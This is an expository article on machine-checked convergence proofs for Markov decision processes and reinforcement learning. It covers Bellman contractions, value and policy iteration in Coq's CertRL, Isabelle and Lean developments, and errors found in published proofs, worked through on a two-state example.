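# Machine-checked convergence proofs for Markov decision processes and reinforcement learning

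## Decision processes, learning algorithms and proof assistants

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of repeated choice under uncertainty. At every step an agent is in some state and picks an action. It receives a reward and moves to a next state at random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. People use MDPs in robotics, in stock control, and to decide matters such as when a company should replace its vehicles. MDPs are also the usual setting for reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and error. Textbooks contain proofs that the standard algorithms for MDPs converge to the right answer. Since about 2020, several researchers have rewritten some of these proofs in proof assistants, programs that check each step of an argument against the rules of logic.

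### States, policies and values

A finite MDP consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a reward $r(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and a probability $p(s' \mid s,a)$ that this action leads to state $s'$. A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions. It is stationary if the choice depends only on the current state, and history-dependent if the choice may also depend on earlier states and actions. A stationary policy may be randomized, and $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that it picks $a$ in $s$.

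To compare policies one needs a number for each state. The discount factor $\gamma$, which is at least 0 and less than 1, supplies it: a reward that arrives $k$ steps from now counts for $\gamma^k$ times its face value. The value function of a policy is the expected discounted sum of rewards from each starting state,

$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{k+1} \;\middle|\; S_0 = s\right],$$

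where $R_{k+1}$ is the reward for the action at step $k$. Because $\gamma$ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded, the sum is always finite. The action value is the same quantity with the first action fixed in advance:

$$q_\pi(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V_\pi(s').$$

The optimal value $V^*(s)$ is the best that any policy can achieve from $s$, and $q^*(s,a)$ is the best it can achieve when its first action in $s$ is $a$. A theorem is needed to show that a single stationary policy reaches the optimum in every state.

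Values have to be consistent with each other. What a state is worth today must equal the immediate reward plus the discounted worth of wherever the agent lands. The two Bellman operators, which carry the name of the mathematician Richard Bellman, turn this requirement into a map. Each takes a guess $v$ at the values and returns a new guess:

$$(T_\pi v)(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\Big[r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')\Big],$$

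$$(T_* v)(s) = \max_a \Big[r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')\Big].$$

The Bellman operator for a given policy leaves only $V_\pi$ unchanged, and the Bellman optimality operator, which takes the best action in each state, leaves only $V^*$ unchanged. These fixed points are unique because both operators are contractions, which shrink the distance between any two guesses by multiplying it by at most $\gamma$. The optimality operator also has a version for action values, with fixed point $q^*$. *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (Zhang, 2025) uses this version because Q-learning estimates action values.

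### A two-state example

Let $\gamma = 0.9$ and take two states, A and B. In A the agent can "stay", which gives a reward of 1 and keeps it in A, or "go", which gives a reward of 0 and moves it to B with probability 0.5, otherwise leaving it in A. In B the agent has no choice to make and receives a reward of 2 at every step forever.

State B is the easy one. Its value satisfies $V^*(B) = 2 + 0.9\,V^*(B)$, so $V^*(B) = 20$. In A, an agent that always stays earns $1/(1-0.9) = 10$. An agent that keeps choosing "go" until it works has a value $x$ with

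$$x = 0 + 0.9\,(0.5 \cdot 20 + 0.5\,x) = 9 + 0.45\,x,$$

which gives $x = 9/0.55 \approx 16.36$.

That is more than 10, but there are many other policies. The agent could stay for a while and then go, or decide by coin toss. The optimality operator accounts for all of them at once. If the guess is 16.36 for A and 20 for B, then in A "stay" scores $1 + 0.9 \cdot 16.36 \approx 15.73$ and "go" scores 16.36. The maximum is 16.36, so the operator returns the guess unchanged. Only $V^*$ has this property, so $V^*(A) \approx 16.36$ and "go" is the optimal action.

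With the discount factor $\gamma$ left as a variable, the same algebra shows that "go" beats "stay" only when $\gamma$ is above 2/3. At $\gamma = 0.5$, staying in A is worth 2 and going is worth about 1.33, because the rewards in B come later and are heavily discounted.

### Planning and learning

That calculation relied on knowing the number 0.5. Computing a policy from known transition probabilities is called planning, and the two classical planning methods are short enough to run by hand here.

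Value iteration repeatedly applies the optimality operator to a starting guess. From zero for both states, the guesses for A and B are 1 and 2 after one round, then 1.9 and 3.8, then 2.71 and 5.42, then about 3.66 and 6.88. In A, "stay" attains the maximum in the first three rounds and "go" does from the fourth round on, long before the guesses approach 16.36 and 20. Policy iteration updates the policy instead. If it starts with "stay", whose values are 10 and 20, then "go" scores 13.5 against 10 in A, so the algorithm switches to "go". It then computes the values of "go", finds that "stay" now scores less, and stops.

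A learning agent is not given the transition probability of 0.5, so it tries "go" and observes the next state. Q-learning keeps a table of action values and, after each transition, moves one entry a little towards the reward plus the discounted best entry for the new state. If the rest of the table is already correct, an attempt that reaches B moves the entry for "go" towards $0.9 \cdot 20 = 18$, and a failed attempt moves it towards about 14.73. The two outcomes are equally likely, so these targets average to the correct value, 16.36. Temporal-difference (TD) learning uses a similar update to estimate the values of a fixed policy, and linear TD represents those values as a weighted sum of state features instead of storing them in a table.

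This kind of procedure, which solves an equation by making small corrections from noisy samples, is called stochastic approximation. The corrections have to shrink over time, or the noise never dies out. Even then, convergence can only be almost sure, which means that it happens with probability 1 over the random runs. Convergence also depends on the data. In the two-state example, an agent that keeps trying "go" leaves A after two attempts on average and never comes back, so it cannot learn the value of "go" from one uninterrupted run, however long.

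In *Learning and Planning in Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, Wan, Naik and Sutton (2020) make the same distinction between learning algorithms, which use experience, and planning algorithms, which use a model of the MDP. They add a third group, which first learns a model and then plans with it. The update formula alone does not determine the category, since their own update gives a learning algorithm when applied to real transitions and a planning algorithm when applied to transitions that a model generates.

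The literature on checked proofs does not use these labels consistently. *CertRL*, the Coq development that Vajjha, Shinnar and colleagues presented in January 2021, calls value and policy iteration two canonical reinforcement learning algorithms. Zhang classifies that work, and the Isabelle proofs of the same methods, as dynamic programming because the algorithms contain no randomness. They use the transition probabilities as numbers and never draw a sample. Reinforcement learning courses teach both methods, so the *CertRL* usage is not unusual, but Zhang's distinction is more useful for reading the theorems. A convergence proof for value iteration covers an agent that already has the full table of probabilities and does not carry over to one that has to learn them.

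### What a proof assistant checks

An ordinary mathematical proof is meant to persuade experts and leaves many details for them to fill in. Chevallier (2024), in *Verification using Formalised Mathematics and Theorem Proving of Reinforcement and Deep Learning*, explains the formal alternative, which fixes a small set of inference rules that apply to strings of symbols purely by their shape. Anyone can inspect the rules, and a computer can check that each step of a proof follows one of them, even when the proof is thousands of lines long. In a proof assistant, a deliberately small program called the kernel does this checking, and the rest of the software helps the user find and organize the proof.

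Here is the conclusion of one of the theorems in Zhang's development:

```
∃! μ : S → ℝ, StochasticVec μ ∧ Stationary μ P
```

In words, there is exactly one function μ from states to real numbers that is a stochastic vector and is stationary under P, the table of transition probabilities once a policy has fixed the choice of actions. A stochastic vector, as defined earlier, has non-negative entries that add up to 1. "Stationary" means that if the state has distribution μ now, it also has distribution μ one step later.

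The theorem also requires P to be irreducible, meaning that every state can reach every other, and aperiodic, meaning that returns to a state do not follow a fixed cycle. The two-state example under "go" has exactly one stationary distribution, with all the probability on B. But B never leads back to A, so P is not irreducible, and a Lean user cannot apply the theorem to it. A human reader might accept the conclusion anyway because it is obviously true, but proving it in Lean requires a different theorem.

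The kernel cannot check whether the definitions mean what their names suggest. If someone had defined "stationary" wrongly, the kernel would still accept a proof about the wrong notion. Zhang separates writing the formal statement from proving it, and leaves the first to the judgement of human experts because no general automatic test exists for it.

The three relevant proof assistants are Coq, Isabelle/HOL and Lean. Coq is based on constructive logic and has large mathematical libraries. Its developers renamed it Rocq in 2025, but most of the papers use the old name. Isabelle/HOL uses higher-order logic and comes with tools that turn definitions into runnable programs and a large public archive of proofs. Lean represents each theorem as a type and each proof as an object of that type, and its users share one large library, Mathlib.

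The work is still slow, but faster than it was. Zhang started with no knowledge of Lean and finished in three months of part-time work, using language models to learn Lean, search for information and prove small lemmas. In November 2025, Zhang thought the models could not have done the project alone or with only a little human help. That opinion soon looked dated, because *ProofLoom* (2026), released the following September, is a fully automated system of language-model agents for the neighbouring field of stochastic optimization. It takes a published algorithm with its convergence theorem and proof, and writes the Lean version along with any background theory missing from Mathlib.

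### Errors in published proofs

One reason to machine-check convergence proofs, even for widely accepted theorems, is that some published proofs have been wrong. Zhang lists three documented cases.

Degris, White and Sutton (2012), in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic*, presented an algorithm in which an "actor" adjusts the parameters of a policy and a "critic" estimates its values, using data from a different, fixed policy. The actor should follow the gradient of the objective, which has two terms, one for the change in the action probabilities and one for the change in the action values. The second is hard to estimate from this kind of data, so they dropped it and gave two theorems to justify the omission. According to the first, a small enough step along the shortened gradient never makes the objective worse. Footnotes at both theorems and at the convergence claim now point to errata, and Zhang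 describes one major result of the accepted version as "entirely wrong". *Convergent Actor-Critic Algorithms Under Off-Policy Training and Function Approximation* (2018) attributes the problem to the actor's update, which on average does not follow the true gradient.

The second case is average-reward learning, where the agent maximizes reward per step without discounting. Yang and colleagues published a convergence proof in 2016, and Wan and colleagues show where it fails. One lemma uses the value of the state the agent happens to reach instead of the expected value over all possible next states. The two are equal if each action has only one possible outcome. The two-state example uses discounted values, but it illustrates the same error: after "go", the next state is worth 20 or 16.36, while the expected value is 18.18. A second lemma contains the same error for rewards. The theorem therefore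 holds only for MDPs without randomness, a restriction the 2016 paper did not state.

Zhang's third case is Vivek Borkar's textbook on stochastic approximation. In the second version, Borkar acknowledges and repairs a major gap in the first. The book teaches the usual way to prove almost sure convergence, which is to compare the noisy estimates with the solution of a differential equation. Zhang says such proofs are full of details and prone to bugs.

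Peer review missed the errors in these cases, but the cases do not show that proof assistants would have been the practical remedy, since human readers found the errors and none of the main formal developments covers off-policy actor-critic or average-reward methods. *Formally Verified Solution Methods for Markov Decision Processes* (Schäffeler, 2025) gives a better example of what formalization itself uncovers. It concerns Gauss-Seidel value iteration, which updates values in place, so that states late in a sweep already use the new values. The convergence proof in Martin Puterman's standard textbook assumes without proof that a single policy attains the relevant maximum in all states. The theorem still holds, but Schäffeler had to construct such a policy to complete the proof in Isabelle.

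Zhang also complains that papers omit measure-theoretic details. A claim about almost all infinite runs requires a probability measure on those runs and a check that the functions involved are measurable and have finite expectations. Zhang knows of no earlier paper in reinforcement learning theory that does all of this. The missing details can probably be supplied for finite MDPs, but Zhang suspects that some published results for infinite MDPs need extra assumptions.

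These proofs also have a practical motive. Some methods for safety-critical reinforcement learning put formal constraints around the learner but assume that the learning code is correct. *CertRL* was a first step towards verifying that code. Schäffeler is concerned with planning software, where coding bugs and rounding errors have produced wrong answers.

### The main developments

The table below leaves out some early versions and some neighbouring work. Chevallier and Jacques Fleuriot had already circulated the Isabelle proofs for value and policy iteration in 2021, and Schäffeler's thesis collects papers with Mohammad Abdulaziz and others. Dvoretzky's theorem, a general convergence result for stochastic approximation from the 1950s, appears twice in the table. Vajjha, Trager and colleagues proved it in Coq (*Formalization of a Stochastic Approximation Theorem*, 2022), and Chevallier later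 proved it in Isabelle. *TorchLean* (2026) is mainly a Lean framework for neural networks, with a smaller part on MDPs.

Machine-checked proofs also exist for bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards and has no state to track. These proofs bound the regret, which is the reward lost by not choosing the best option from the start. *Discrete Upper Confidence Bound Algorithm in HOL* (Faber, 2025) proves such a bound in Isabelle for the well-known upper confidence bound algorithm, and *Bandit algorithms in Lean* (Degenne and Rauber) proves bounds for the same algorithm and a simpler one.

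| Year | Prover | Algorithm or theorem | Kind of result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Coq | Value iteration, policy iteration | Convergence to the optimum | Vajjha and colleagues, *CertRL* |
| 2022 | Coq | Dvoretzky's theorem | Almost sure convergence of a class of noisy iterations | Vajjha and colleagues |
| 2023 | Isabelle/HOL | Value iteration, policy iteration and variants | Optimality proofs and runnable programs | Schäffeler |
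| 2024 | Isabelle/HOL | Value iteration, policy iteration, Dvoretzky's theorem | Convergence; no convergence proof for Q-learning itself | Chevallier |
| 2025 | Isabelle/HOL | Approximate policy iteration for compactly described MDPs | Runnable program with a checker for solutions from outside solvers | Schäffeler |
| 2025 | Isabelle/HOL | Interval iteration | Floating-point program with guaranteed bounds on the probability of reaching a target | Schäffeler |
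| 2025 | Lean | Q-learning, linear TD learning | Almost sure convergence from one continuing run | Zhang |
| 2026 | Lean | Bellman operators, including for infinite state spaces | Contraction for bounded value functions | *TorchLean* |

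## Bellman operators as contractions: the Coq proof of value and policy iteration

CertRL, the Coq library of Vajjha and colleagues, is part of IBM's *FormalML*, a repository that IBM still labels an alpha release. The core of CertRL's convergence argument is that a Bellman operator shrinks distances between value functions, so applying it repeatedly leads to one fixed point. A few inequalities then identify that fixed point as the optimal value function. The proof also needs Coq definitions of a state, a random step and a long-term value, and the meaning of the final theorems depends on those definitions.

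### States, actions and random steps

In CertRL an MDP is a record, a bundle of named fields, containing a type of states, a separate type of actions for each state, proofs that all these types are finite and non-empty, a transition function and a reward function. The two-state example therefore needs no dummy actions, since A can have "stay" and "go" while B has a single action. The reward can also depend on the next state, so $r(s,a)$ in the earlier formulas is an average over next states. Rewards are bounded in absolute value because there are finitely many states and actions. CertRL includes a proof of this bound, which makes the infinite discounted sums converge.

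A probability distribution is a finite list of weighted outcomes together with a proof that the weights add up to 1:

```
outcomes : list (nonnegreal * A)
sum1 : list_fst_sum outcomes = R1
```

Here `A` is any type of outcomes (not state A of the example), `nonnegreal` is the type of non-negative real numbers, and `R1` is the number 1. For instance, the action "go" in state A has the list (0.5, A), (0.5, B).

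Two operations build new distributions from old ones. The operation `ret` turns an outcome $x$ into the distribution with all its weight on $x$. The operation `bind` takes a distribution $p$ and a function $f$ that assigns a further distribution to every outcome of $p$. It draws an outcome from $p$, then draws from the distribution that $f$ assigns to it. The probability of ending at $b$ is therefore

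$$(\mathsf{bind}\;p\;f)(b) = \sum_a p(a)\, f(a)(b).$$

Distributions with these two operations form a monad, a structure from category theory that functional programmers use to chain computations. This one is called the finitary Giry monad, after Michèle Giry, who defined the version for general probability measures in 1982. It satisfies the three monad laws: a `ret` before or after a `bind` changes nothing, and the grouping of chained binds does not affect the result.

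Now chain two steps. Let $f(x)$ be the distribution of the next state when the process is in $x$, and let $g$ do the same for the step after that. Starting from $x$, the distribution after both steps is $\mathsf{bind}\;(f(x))\;g$, and substituting into the definition gives the probability of reaching $c$:

$$\big(\mathsf{bind}\;(f(x))\;g\big)(c) = \sum_b f(x)(b)\, g(b)(c).$$

This is the Chapman-Kolmogorov formula. To get from $x$ to $c$ in two steps, the process has to pass through some state $b$, so the formula sums over every possible $b$. If the agent starts in A and chooses "go" whenever it is there, then after two steps it is in A with probability $0.5 \cdot 0.5 = 0.25$ and in B with probability $0.5 \cdot 0.5 + 0.5 \cdot 1 = 0.75$.

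The same sum gives one entry in the product of two transition matrices, and most treatments of MDPs use matrices at this point. Vajjha and colleagues would then have had to prove a series of facts about stochastic matrices in Coq. With `bind` they need none of them. Repeating the operation $k$ times gives the distribution of the state after $k$ steps under a policy $\pi$, and averaging the reward over that distribution gives the expected reward $r_k^\pi(s)$. The value of the policy is then a series of ordinary numbers:

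$$V_\pi(s) = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, r_k^\pi(s).$$

In the example, an agent that starts in A and keeps choosing "go" is still in A after $k$ steps with probability $0.5^k$, so its expected reward at that step is $2(1 - 0.5^k)$. The discounted series sums to $2/(1-0.9) - 2/(1-0.45) = 20 - 3.64 = 16.36$, the same value the Bellman equation gave earlier. The Coq proof includes a lemma that the series satisfies $V_\pi = T_\pi V_\pi$ in general.

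### Why the optimality operator shrinks distances

The distance between two guesses $v$ and $w$ is their largest disagreement in any state, $\|v-w\| = \max_s |v(s)-w(s)|$, also known as the sup-norm distance. The claim is that the Bellman optimality operator satisfies

$$\|T_* v - T_* w\| \le \gamma\, \|v - w\|.$$

For the proof, write $d$ for $\|v-w\|$ and write $Q_v(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s')$ for the score of an action under the guess $v$. When one subtracts the scores of the same action under the two guesses, the rewards cancel:

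$$|Q_v(s,a) - Q_w(s,a)| \le \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,|v(s') - w(s')| \le \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, d = \gamma d.$$

This calculation uses only that probabilities are non-negative and add up to 1. It remains to deal with the maximum. Let $a$ be an action with the highest score in $s$ under $v$. Then

$$(T_* v)(s) = Q_v(s,a) \le Q_w(s,a) + \gamma d \le (T_* w)(s) + \gamma d,$$

because the highest score under $w$ is at least the score of this particular $a$. The same argument with $v$ and $w$ exchanged gives $(T_* w)(s) \le (T_* v)(s) + \gamma d$. The two values thus differ by at most $\gamma d$ in every state, which is the claim. The best action under $v$ and the best action under $w$ may well be different, and the proof does not need them to agree. For the operator $T_\pi$ of a fixed policy, the argument is the same without the maximum.

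In general, no contraction factor smaller than $\gamma$ works. In the example, the guess (0, 0) is at distance 20 from the optimal values (16.36, 20). Applying $T_*$ once gives (1, 2), at distance 18, which is exactly 0.9 times as far.

Both operators are also monotone. If $v \le w$, meaning $v(s) \le w(s)$ in every state $s$, then every action has at least as high a value under $w$ as under $v$, so $T_* v \le T_* w$. Coq proofs of contraction and monotonicity exist for both operators.

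### Banach's theorem

A metric space is complete if every sequence whose terms eventually lie arbitrarily close to one another has a limit in the space. Let $F$ map a non-empty complete metric space to itself, with $d(F(x),F(y)) \le c\,d(x,y)$ for some fixed $c < 1$. By Banach's theorem, $F$ has exactly one fixed point $x^*$, and the iterates $x_0, F(x_0), F(F(x_0)), \dots$ converge to it from every starting point $x_0$.

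Each move from one iterate to the next is at most $c$ times as long as the previous one, so by the geometric series, all the moves after the $n$-th add up to at most $c^n/(1-c)$ times the length of the first. This bound goes to zero, so the iterates converge, and their limit is a fixed point because $F$ is continuous. If $x$ and $y$ are both fixed points, then $d(x,y) = d(F(x),F(y)) \le c\,d(x,y)$, so $d(x,y) = 0$.

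Vajjha and colleagues did not need to prove this theorem because Sylvie Boldo and colleagues had already proved it in *A Coq formal proof of the Lax–Milgram theorem* (2017), a paper on the mathematics behind the finite element method in engineering simulation. CertRL adds the proof that functions from a finite set of states to the real numbers form a complete space under the sup-norm distance.

It follows that $T_*$ has a unique fixed point $\hat V$, and that value iteration converges to $\hat V$ from any starting guess. CertRL defines the optimal value $V^*(s)$ as the largest $V_\pi(s)$ over all stationary policies $\pi$, so proving that $\hat V = V^*$ requires a separate argument.

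### Contraction coinduction

Feys, Hansen and Moss (2018), in *Long-Term Values in Markov Decision Processes, (Co)Algebraically*, introduced a rule for exactly this kind of argument, and CertRL follows their treatment closely. They call it contraction coinduction. Suppose that $F$ is a contraction with fixed point $x^*$ and is also monotone. Then

$$x \le F(x) \;\Rightarrow\; x \le x^*, \qquad\qquad F(x) \le x \;\Rightarrow\; x^* \le x.$$

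To prove the left-hand rule, we apply $F$ repeatedly to both sides of $x \le F(x)$. Monotonicity gives $x \le F(x) \le F(F(x)) \le \dots$, so every iterate lies in the set of points that are at least $x$. By Banach's theorem, the iterates converge to $x^*$. The set is closed, meaning it contains the limits of its convergent sequences, so it contains $x^*$. The proof of the other rule is the same with the inequalities reversed.

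A single application of $F$ is thus enough to tell whether a guess lies above or below the fixed point, without computing the fixed point itself. In the example, always staying has the values (10, 20), and $T_*$ maps them to (13.5, 20), which is at least as large in both states. Hence (10, 20) is at most $\hat V$.

Contraction alone does not guarantee that a point lies below the fixed point when the map increases every coordinate of that point. The map $F(x,y) = (-0.9y,\, 0)$ is a contraction with factor 0.9 and has the fixed point (0, 0). It sends (0.5, −1) to (0.9, 0), which is larger in both coordinates, but 0.5 is above 0. The minus sign makes this map reverse the order in one coordinate. Bellman operators preserve order because they weight the values of next states by probabilities, which are never negative.

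The rule is a special case of metric coinduction, which Kozen and Ruozzi applied to Markov chains, MDPs and infinite streams in *Applications of Metric Coinduction* (2009). In the general version, if $F$ preserves a closed property that holds of at least one point, the property also holds of the fixed point. The proof has a base case and a step, like ordinary induction, but its conclusion concerns the limit. *Universal Reinforcement Learning in Coalgebras* (2025) mentions another application by Kozen and Ruozzi, a proof that an irreducible and aperiodic Markov chain converges to its stationary distribution.

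This rule suits a proof assistant because the argument about limits occurs once, inside the rule, and the user then only has to check inequalities. The relevant sets of value functions must still be proved closed, and here Vajjha and colleagues go beyond Coq's constructive logic by reasoning classically. They also assume functional extensionality, the principle that two functions are equal if they agree on every input.

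### The greedy policy attains V*

Two applications of the rule now settle the relation between $\hat V$ and policies. Take any stationary policy $\sigma$. In every state $T_*$ uses the best action and $T_\sigma$ uses the action that $\sigma$ prescribes, so $T_\sigma v \le T_* v$ for every guess $v$. With $V_\sigma$ as the guess,

$$V_\sigma = T_\sigma V_\sigma \le T_* V_\sigma,$$

and contraction coinduction with $F = T_*$ gives $V_\sigma \le \hat V$. No stationary policy does better than $\hat V$ in any state.

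For the other half, let $\sigma_*$ be the greedy policy, which picks in each state an action with the highest score under $\hat V$. Then $T_{\sigma_*} \hat V = T_* \hat V = \hat V$. In particular, $\hat V \le T_{\sigma_*} \hat V$, so contraction coinduction with $F = T_{\sigma_*}$ gives $\hat V \le V_{\sigma_*}$. The upper bound gives the reverse inequality, so $V_{\sigma_*} = \hat V$. Since no policy has a value above $\hat V$, it follows that $V^* = \hat V$.

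The second use of coinduction isn't strictly necessary. $\hat V$ is a fixed point of $T_{\sigma_*}$, and $V_{\sigma_*}$ is the only fixed point of that operator by Banach's theorem, so the two are equal.

The lemma's conclusion in Coq is `ltv gamma pi = V init`, where `ltv` is the long-term value, `pi` the greedy policy, `V` the fixed point and `init` the initial guess for the iteration. Vajjha and colleagues print the Coq proof next to an English one and note that they are about the same length. The comparison slightly favors Coq, because they reworded the English proof to match their library and the Coq proof relies on separately proved lemmas. Still, the steps correspond, and neither proof uses epsilons.

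Before it reaches the greedy policy, the paper argues in prose that one policy must be the best because there are only finitely many. That does not follow, because one policy might be better in state A and another in state B. The Coq definition of $V^*$ avoids the problem by taking the maximum separately in each state. The theorem about the greedy policy then proves that a single policy is best in every state.

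### Value iteration on the two-state example

The table repeats the earlier run of value iteration from zero and adds action scores and distances. Each row gives the scores of the two actions in A, computed from that row's guess, and the higher score becomes the next guess for A.

| $n$ | $V_n(A)$ | $V_n(B)$ | Score of "stay" | Score of "go" | Greedy action in A | Distance to $V^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
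| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | stay | 20 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.9 | 1.35 | stay | 18 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 3.8 | 2.71 | 2.57 | stay | 16.2 |
| 3 | 2.71 | 5.42 | 3.44 | 3.66 | go | 14.58 |
| 4 | 3.66 | 6.88 | 4.29 | 4.74 | go | 13.12 |

The greedy action changes from "stay" to "go" at $V_3$. "Go" scores higher than "stay" exactly when the guess for B exceeds the guess for A by more than $1/0.45 \approx 2.22$. This gap is 1.9 at $V_2$ and 2.71 at $V_3$, and it keeps growing towards $20 - 16.36 = 3.64$, so the greedy action never changes back.

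The policy is therefore correct from $V_3$ onwards, although the values at $V_3$ are still off by more than 14. The distance falls by a tenth per round and takes 73 rounds to drop below 0.01. The convergence theorem, whose proof is checked in Coq, is about the values in the limit. It does not give the round at which the greedy policy becomes optimal, and a real program also needs a stopping threshold.

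### Policy improvement and policy iteration

Policy iteration relies on a different comparison. Suppose that an agent now follows $\sigma$, and that using $\tau$ for one step before going back to $\sigma$ would not make it worse off in any state. The policy improvement theorem states that it can then use $\tau$ at every step and still be no worse off:

$$T_\tau V_\sigma \ge V_\sigma \;\Rightarrow\; V_\tau \ge V_\sigma.$$

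As Feys and colleagues remark, this is not obvious, because the scores used to choose $\tau$ are computed on the assumption that the agent continues with $\sigma$. The proof takes one line by contraction coinduction, with $F = T_\tau$ and $x = V_\sigma$.

The usual textbook proof, which Vajjha and colleagues reproduce from Sutton and Barto's introduction to reinforcement learning, expands a sum instead. It starts from the assumption that one step of $\tau$ followed by $\sigma$ is worth at least $V_\sigma$. It then applies the same assumption to the state after that step, then to the next state, and so on. In the example, let $\sigma$ be "stay" and $\tau$ be "go". The successive expressions for state A have the values

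$$10 \le 13.5 \le 15.08 \le 15.78 \le \dots$$

and they approach 16.36. After $n$ substitutions the expression consists of $n$ expected rewards under $\tau$ plus a remainder, $\gamma^n$ times the expected value of $V_\sigma$ in the state that the agent has reached by then. The proof ends with dots and the infinite sum.

The dots hide the claim that the remainder vanishes. *Bellman Equations and Optimal Policies*, a page of course notes from HTW Dresden, calls this passage from finite sums to an infinite one "dangerous" and says that the missing details would show what goes wrong at $\gamma = 1$. For example, suppose an agent can "exit" for a reward of 1, after which it gets nothing, or "wait" for a reward of 0 and face the same choice again. Without discounting, exiting immediately and waiting once before exiting are both worth 1, so the theorem's assumption holds. But an agent that waits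 forever gets 0, and the remainder stays at 1 however many times we expand. With $\gamma = 0.9$, waiting once before exiting is worth only 0.9, so the assumption fails and no contradiction arises.

For $\gamma$ below 1 the remainder goes to zero, and the gap is not hard to fill. The coinductive proof has no such gap because the proof of Banach's theorem already handles the limit. An older proof of policy improvement uses matrices. It writes $V_\sigma$ as the solution of a linear system, and improvement follows because the inverse matrix $(I - \gamma P)^{-1}$, where $P$ holds the transition probabilities, has no negative entries. Feys and colleagues also derive this fact from contraction coinduction, by applying the rule to the map $X \mapsto I + \gamma P X$, although their own proof does not need it.

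Policy iteration computes $V_{\pi_n}$, chooses a policy $\pi_{n+1}$ that is greedy under those values, and stops when $V_{\pi_{n+1}} = V_{\pi_n}$. A greedy policy satisfies $T_{\pi_{n+1}} V_{\pi_n} = T_* V_{\pi_n} \ge V_{\pi_n}$, so by the improvement theorem the values never decrease. There are finitely many deterministic stationary policies, and hence finitely many value functions, so the values cannot increase forever and the algorithm must stop. The test compares values rather than policies because, if two actions tie, the greedy step could alternate forever between two equally good policies.

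It remains to show that the algorithm stops at the optimum. When the values agree,

$$V_{\pi_n} = V_{\pi_{n+1}} = T_{\pi_{n+1}} V_{\pi_{n+1}} = T_{\pi_{n+1}} V_{\pi_n} = T_* V_{\pi_n},$$

so $V_{\pi_n}$ is a fixed point of the optimality operator, and the only such fixed point is $V^*$.

Vajjha and colleagues count the convergence of policy iteration to the optimum among their main results, but the paper supports it less fully than the corresponding result for value iteration. The paper links to Coq lemmas for the improvement theorem, for the fact that a greedy policy is an improvement, and for the finiteness of the set of policies. It concludes from these lemmas in prose that the algorithm terminates, and it omits the argument that the algorithm stops at an optimal policy. That argument is the single line of equations above, so there is no reason to doubt the result, but the linked lemmas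 cover the improvement step and not the whole loop.

### A fixed number of steps

So far the process never ends and the agent uses the same decision rule at every step. Vajjha and colleagues also treat a process that lasts exactly $n$ steps. A policy is then a list of $n$ decision rules, one for each step, and the rules may differ. Let $V_n^*(s)$ be the largest expected discounted reward that any such list can earn from $s$. Their finite-horizon theorem is

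$$V_0^* = 0, \qquad V_{n+1}^* = T_* V_n^*.$$

The proof splits a list into its first rule and the rest. The value of the list is the immediate reward plus the discounted expected value of the rest from the next state. Maximizing over lists means maximizing over the first rule and over the rest, and the best choice for the rest has value $V_n^*$.

The recursion is the same as value iteration from zero, so each value in the table is the most that an agent can earn in a fixed number of steps. From A, the most is 2.71 with three steps left and 3.66 with four. To earn 3.66, the agent has to choose "go" first and, if the attempt fails, "stay" in the remaining steps, because too few steps then remain for a move to B to be worthwhile. Staying all four times earns 3.44 and choosing "go" all four times earns 3.39, so no stationary policy reaches the optimum.

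The linked Coq version of the theorem maximizes over the whole first decision rule and allows any starting distribution. The version with $T_*$ appears only in the paper. It follows from the Coq version when the process starts in a single state $s$, because then only the rule's action in $s$ matters and the maximum over rules becomes a maximum over actions.

The paper also makes a mistake about this theorem at the end of its section on policy iteration, where it describes the policy $\pi_n$ as optimal when $n$ steps remain. That is true of the greedy policies in value iteration, up to a shift in the numbering, but not of the policies in policy iteration. In the example, policy iteration arrives at "go" after one round, even though "stay" is the better action when one step remains.

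### Which policies and which notion of value

In the infinite-horizon case, CertRL defines $V^*$ as a maximum over stationary, deterministic policies. The two-state example has two such policies, with values (10, 20) and (16.36, 20). An agent that stays three times and then goes, or one that tosses a coin, follows neither policy, and the theorem does not establish whether it could do better. Feys and colleagues cite Puterman's textbook for the classical result that no such agent does better, and the Isabelle developments contain formal proofs. The question could be stated in CertRL, where a policy is an infinite stream of decision rules, but the infinite-horizon theorems cover only streams that repeat one rule forever.

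The other restriction is that CertRL defines value as the series of discounted average rewards, using a distribution over the finite set of states after $k$ steps for each $k$. Textbooks usually define value as an expectation over infinite runs of the process, which requires a probability measure on the set of all such runs. The existence of this measure is a separate theorem in *The Fundamental Theorem*, a chapter of RL Theory's lecture notes. Vajjha and colleagues argue that the definition through runs is hard to work with and unnecessary, because people rarely make statements about the whole set of runs.

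The two definitions give the same values because bounded rewards and a discount factor below 1 allow the sum and the expectation to be exchanged. The series is not enough for other questions, however. An agent in A that keeps choosing "go" gets a return of 18 if the first attempt works, 16.2 if it takes two attempts, 14.58 if it takes three, and so on. The series gives the average of 16.36 but not the probability of a return below 15, which is one in four. Statements about whole runs, such as the almost sure convergence of Q-learning, are more common in learning than in planning.

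## Optimality over all policies in Isabelle/HOL

Finding the probability of a return below 15 requires probabilities for whole runs. Johannes Hölzl constructed these in Isabelle, first for Markov chains, which have no choice of action, and later for MDPs. In *Markov Decision Processes with Rewards*, Schäffeler and Abdulaziz (2026) adapt his construction and use it to prove that if every state has finitely many actions, some stationary policy does at least as well as every other policy, including those that use the whole past. This is a stronger optimality theorem than CertRL's.

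### A probability measure on runs

A run is an infinite sequence of state-action pairs that begins in the starting state. Given the pairs so far, the process draws the next state from the transition probabilities, and the policy then draws an action. Multiplying these one-step probabilities gives the probability of any finite beginning of a run. In the two-state example, an agent that keeps choosing "go" fails once and then reaches B with probability 0.5 · 0.5 = 0.25.

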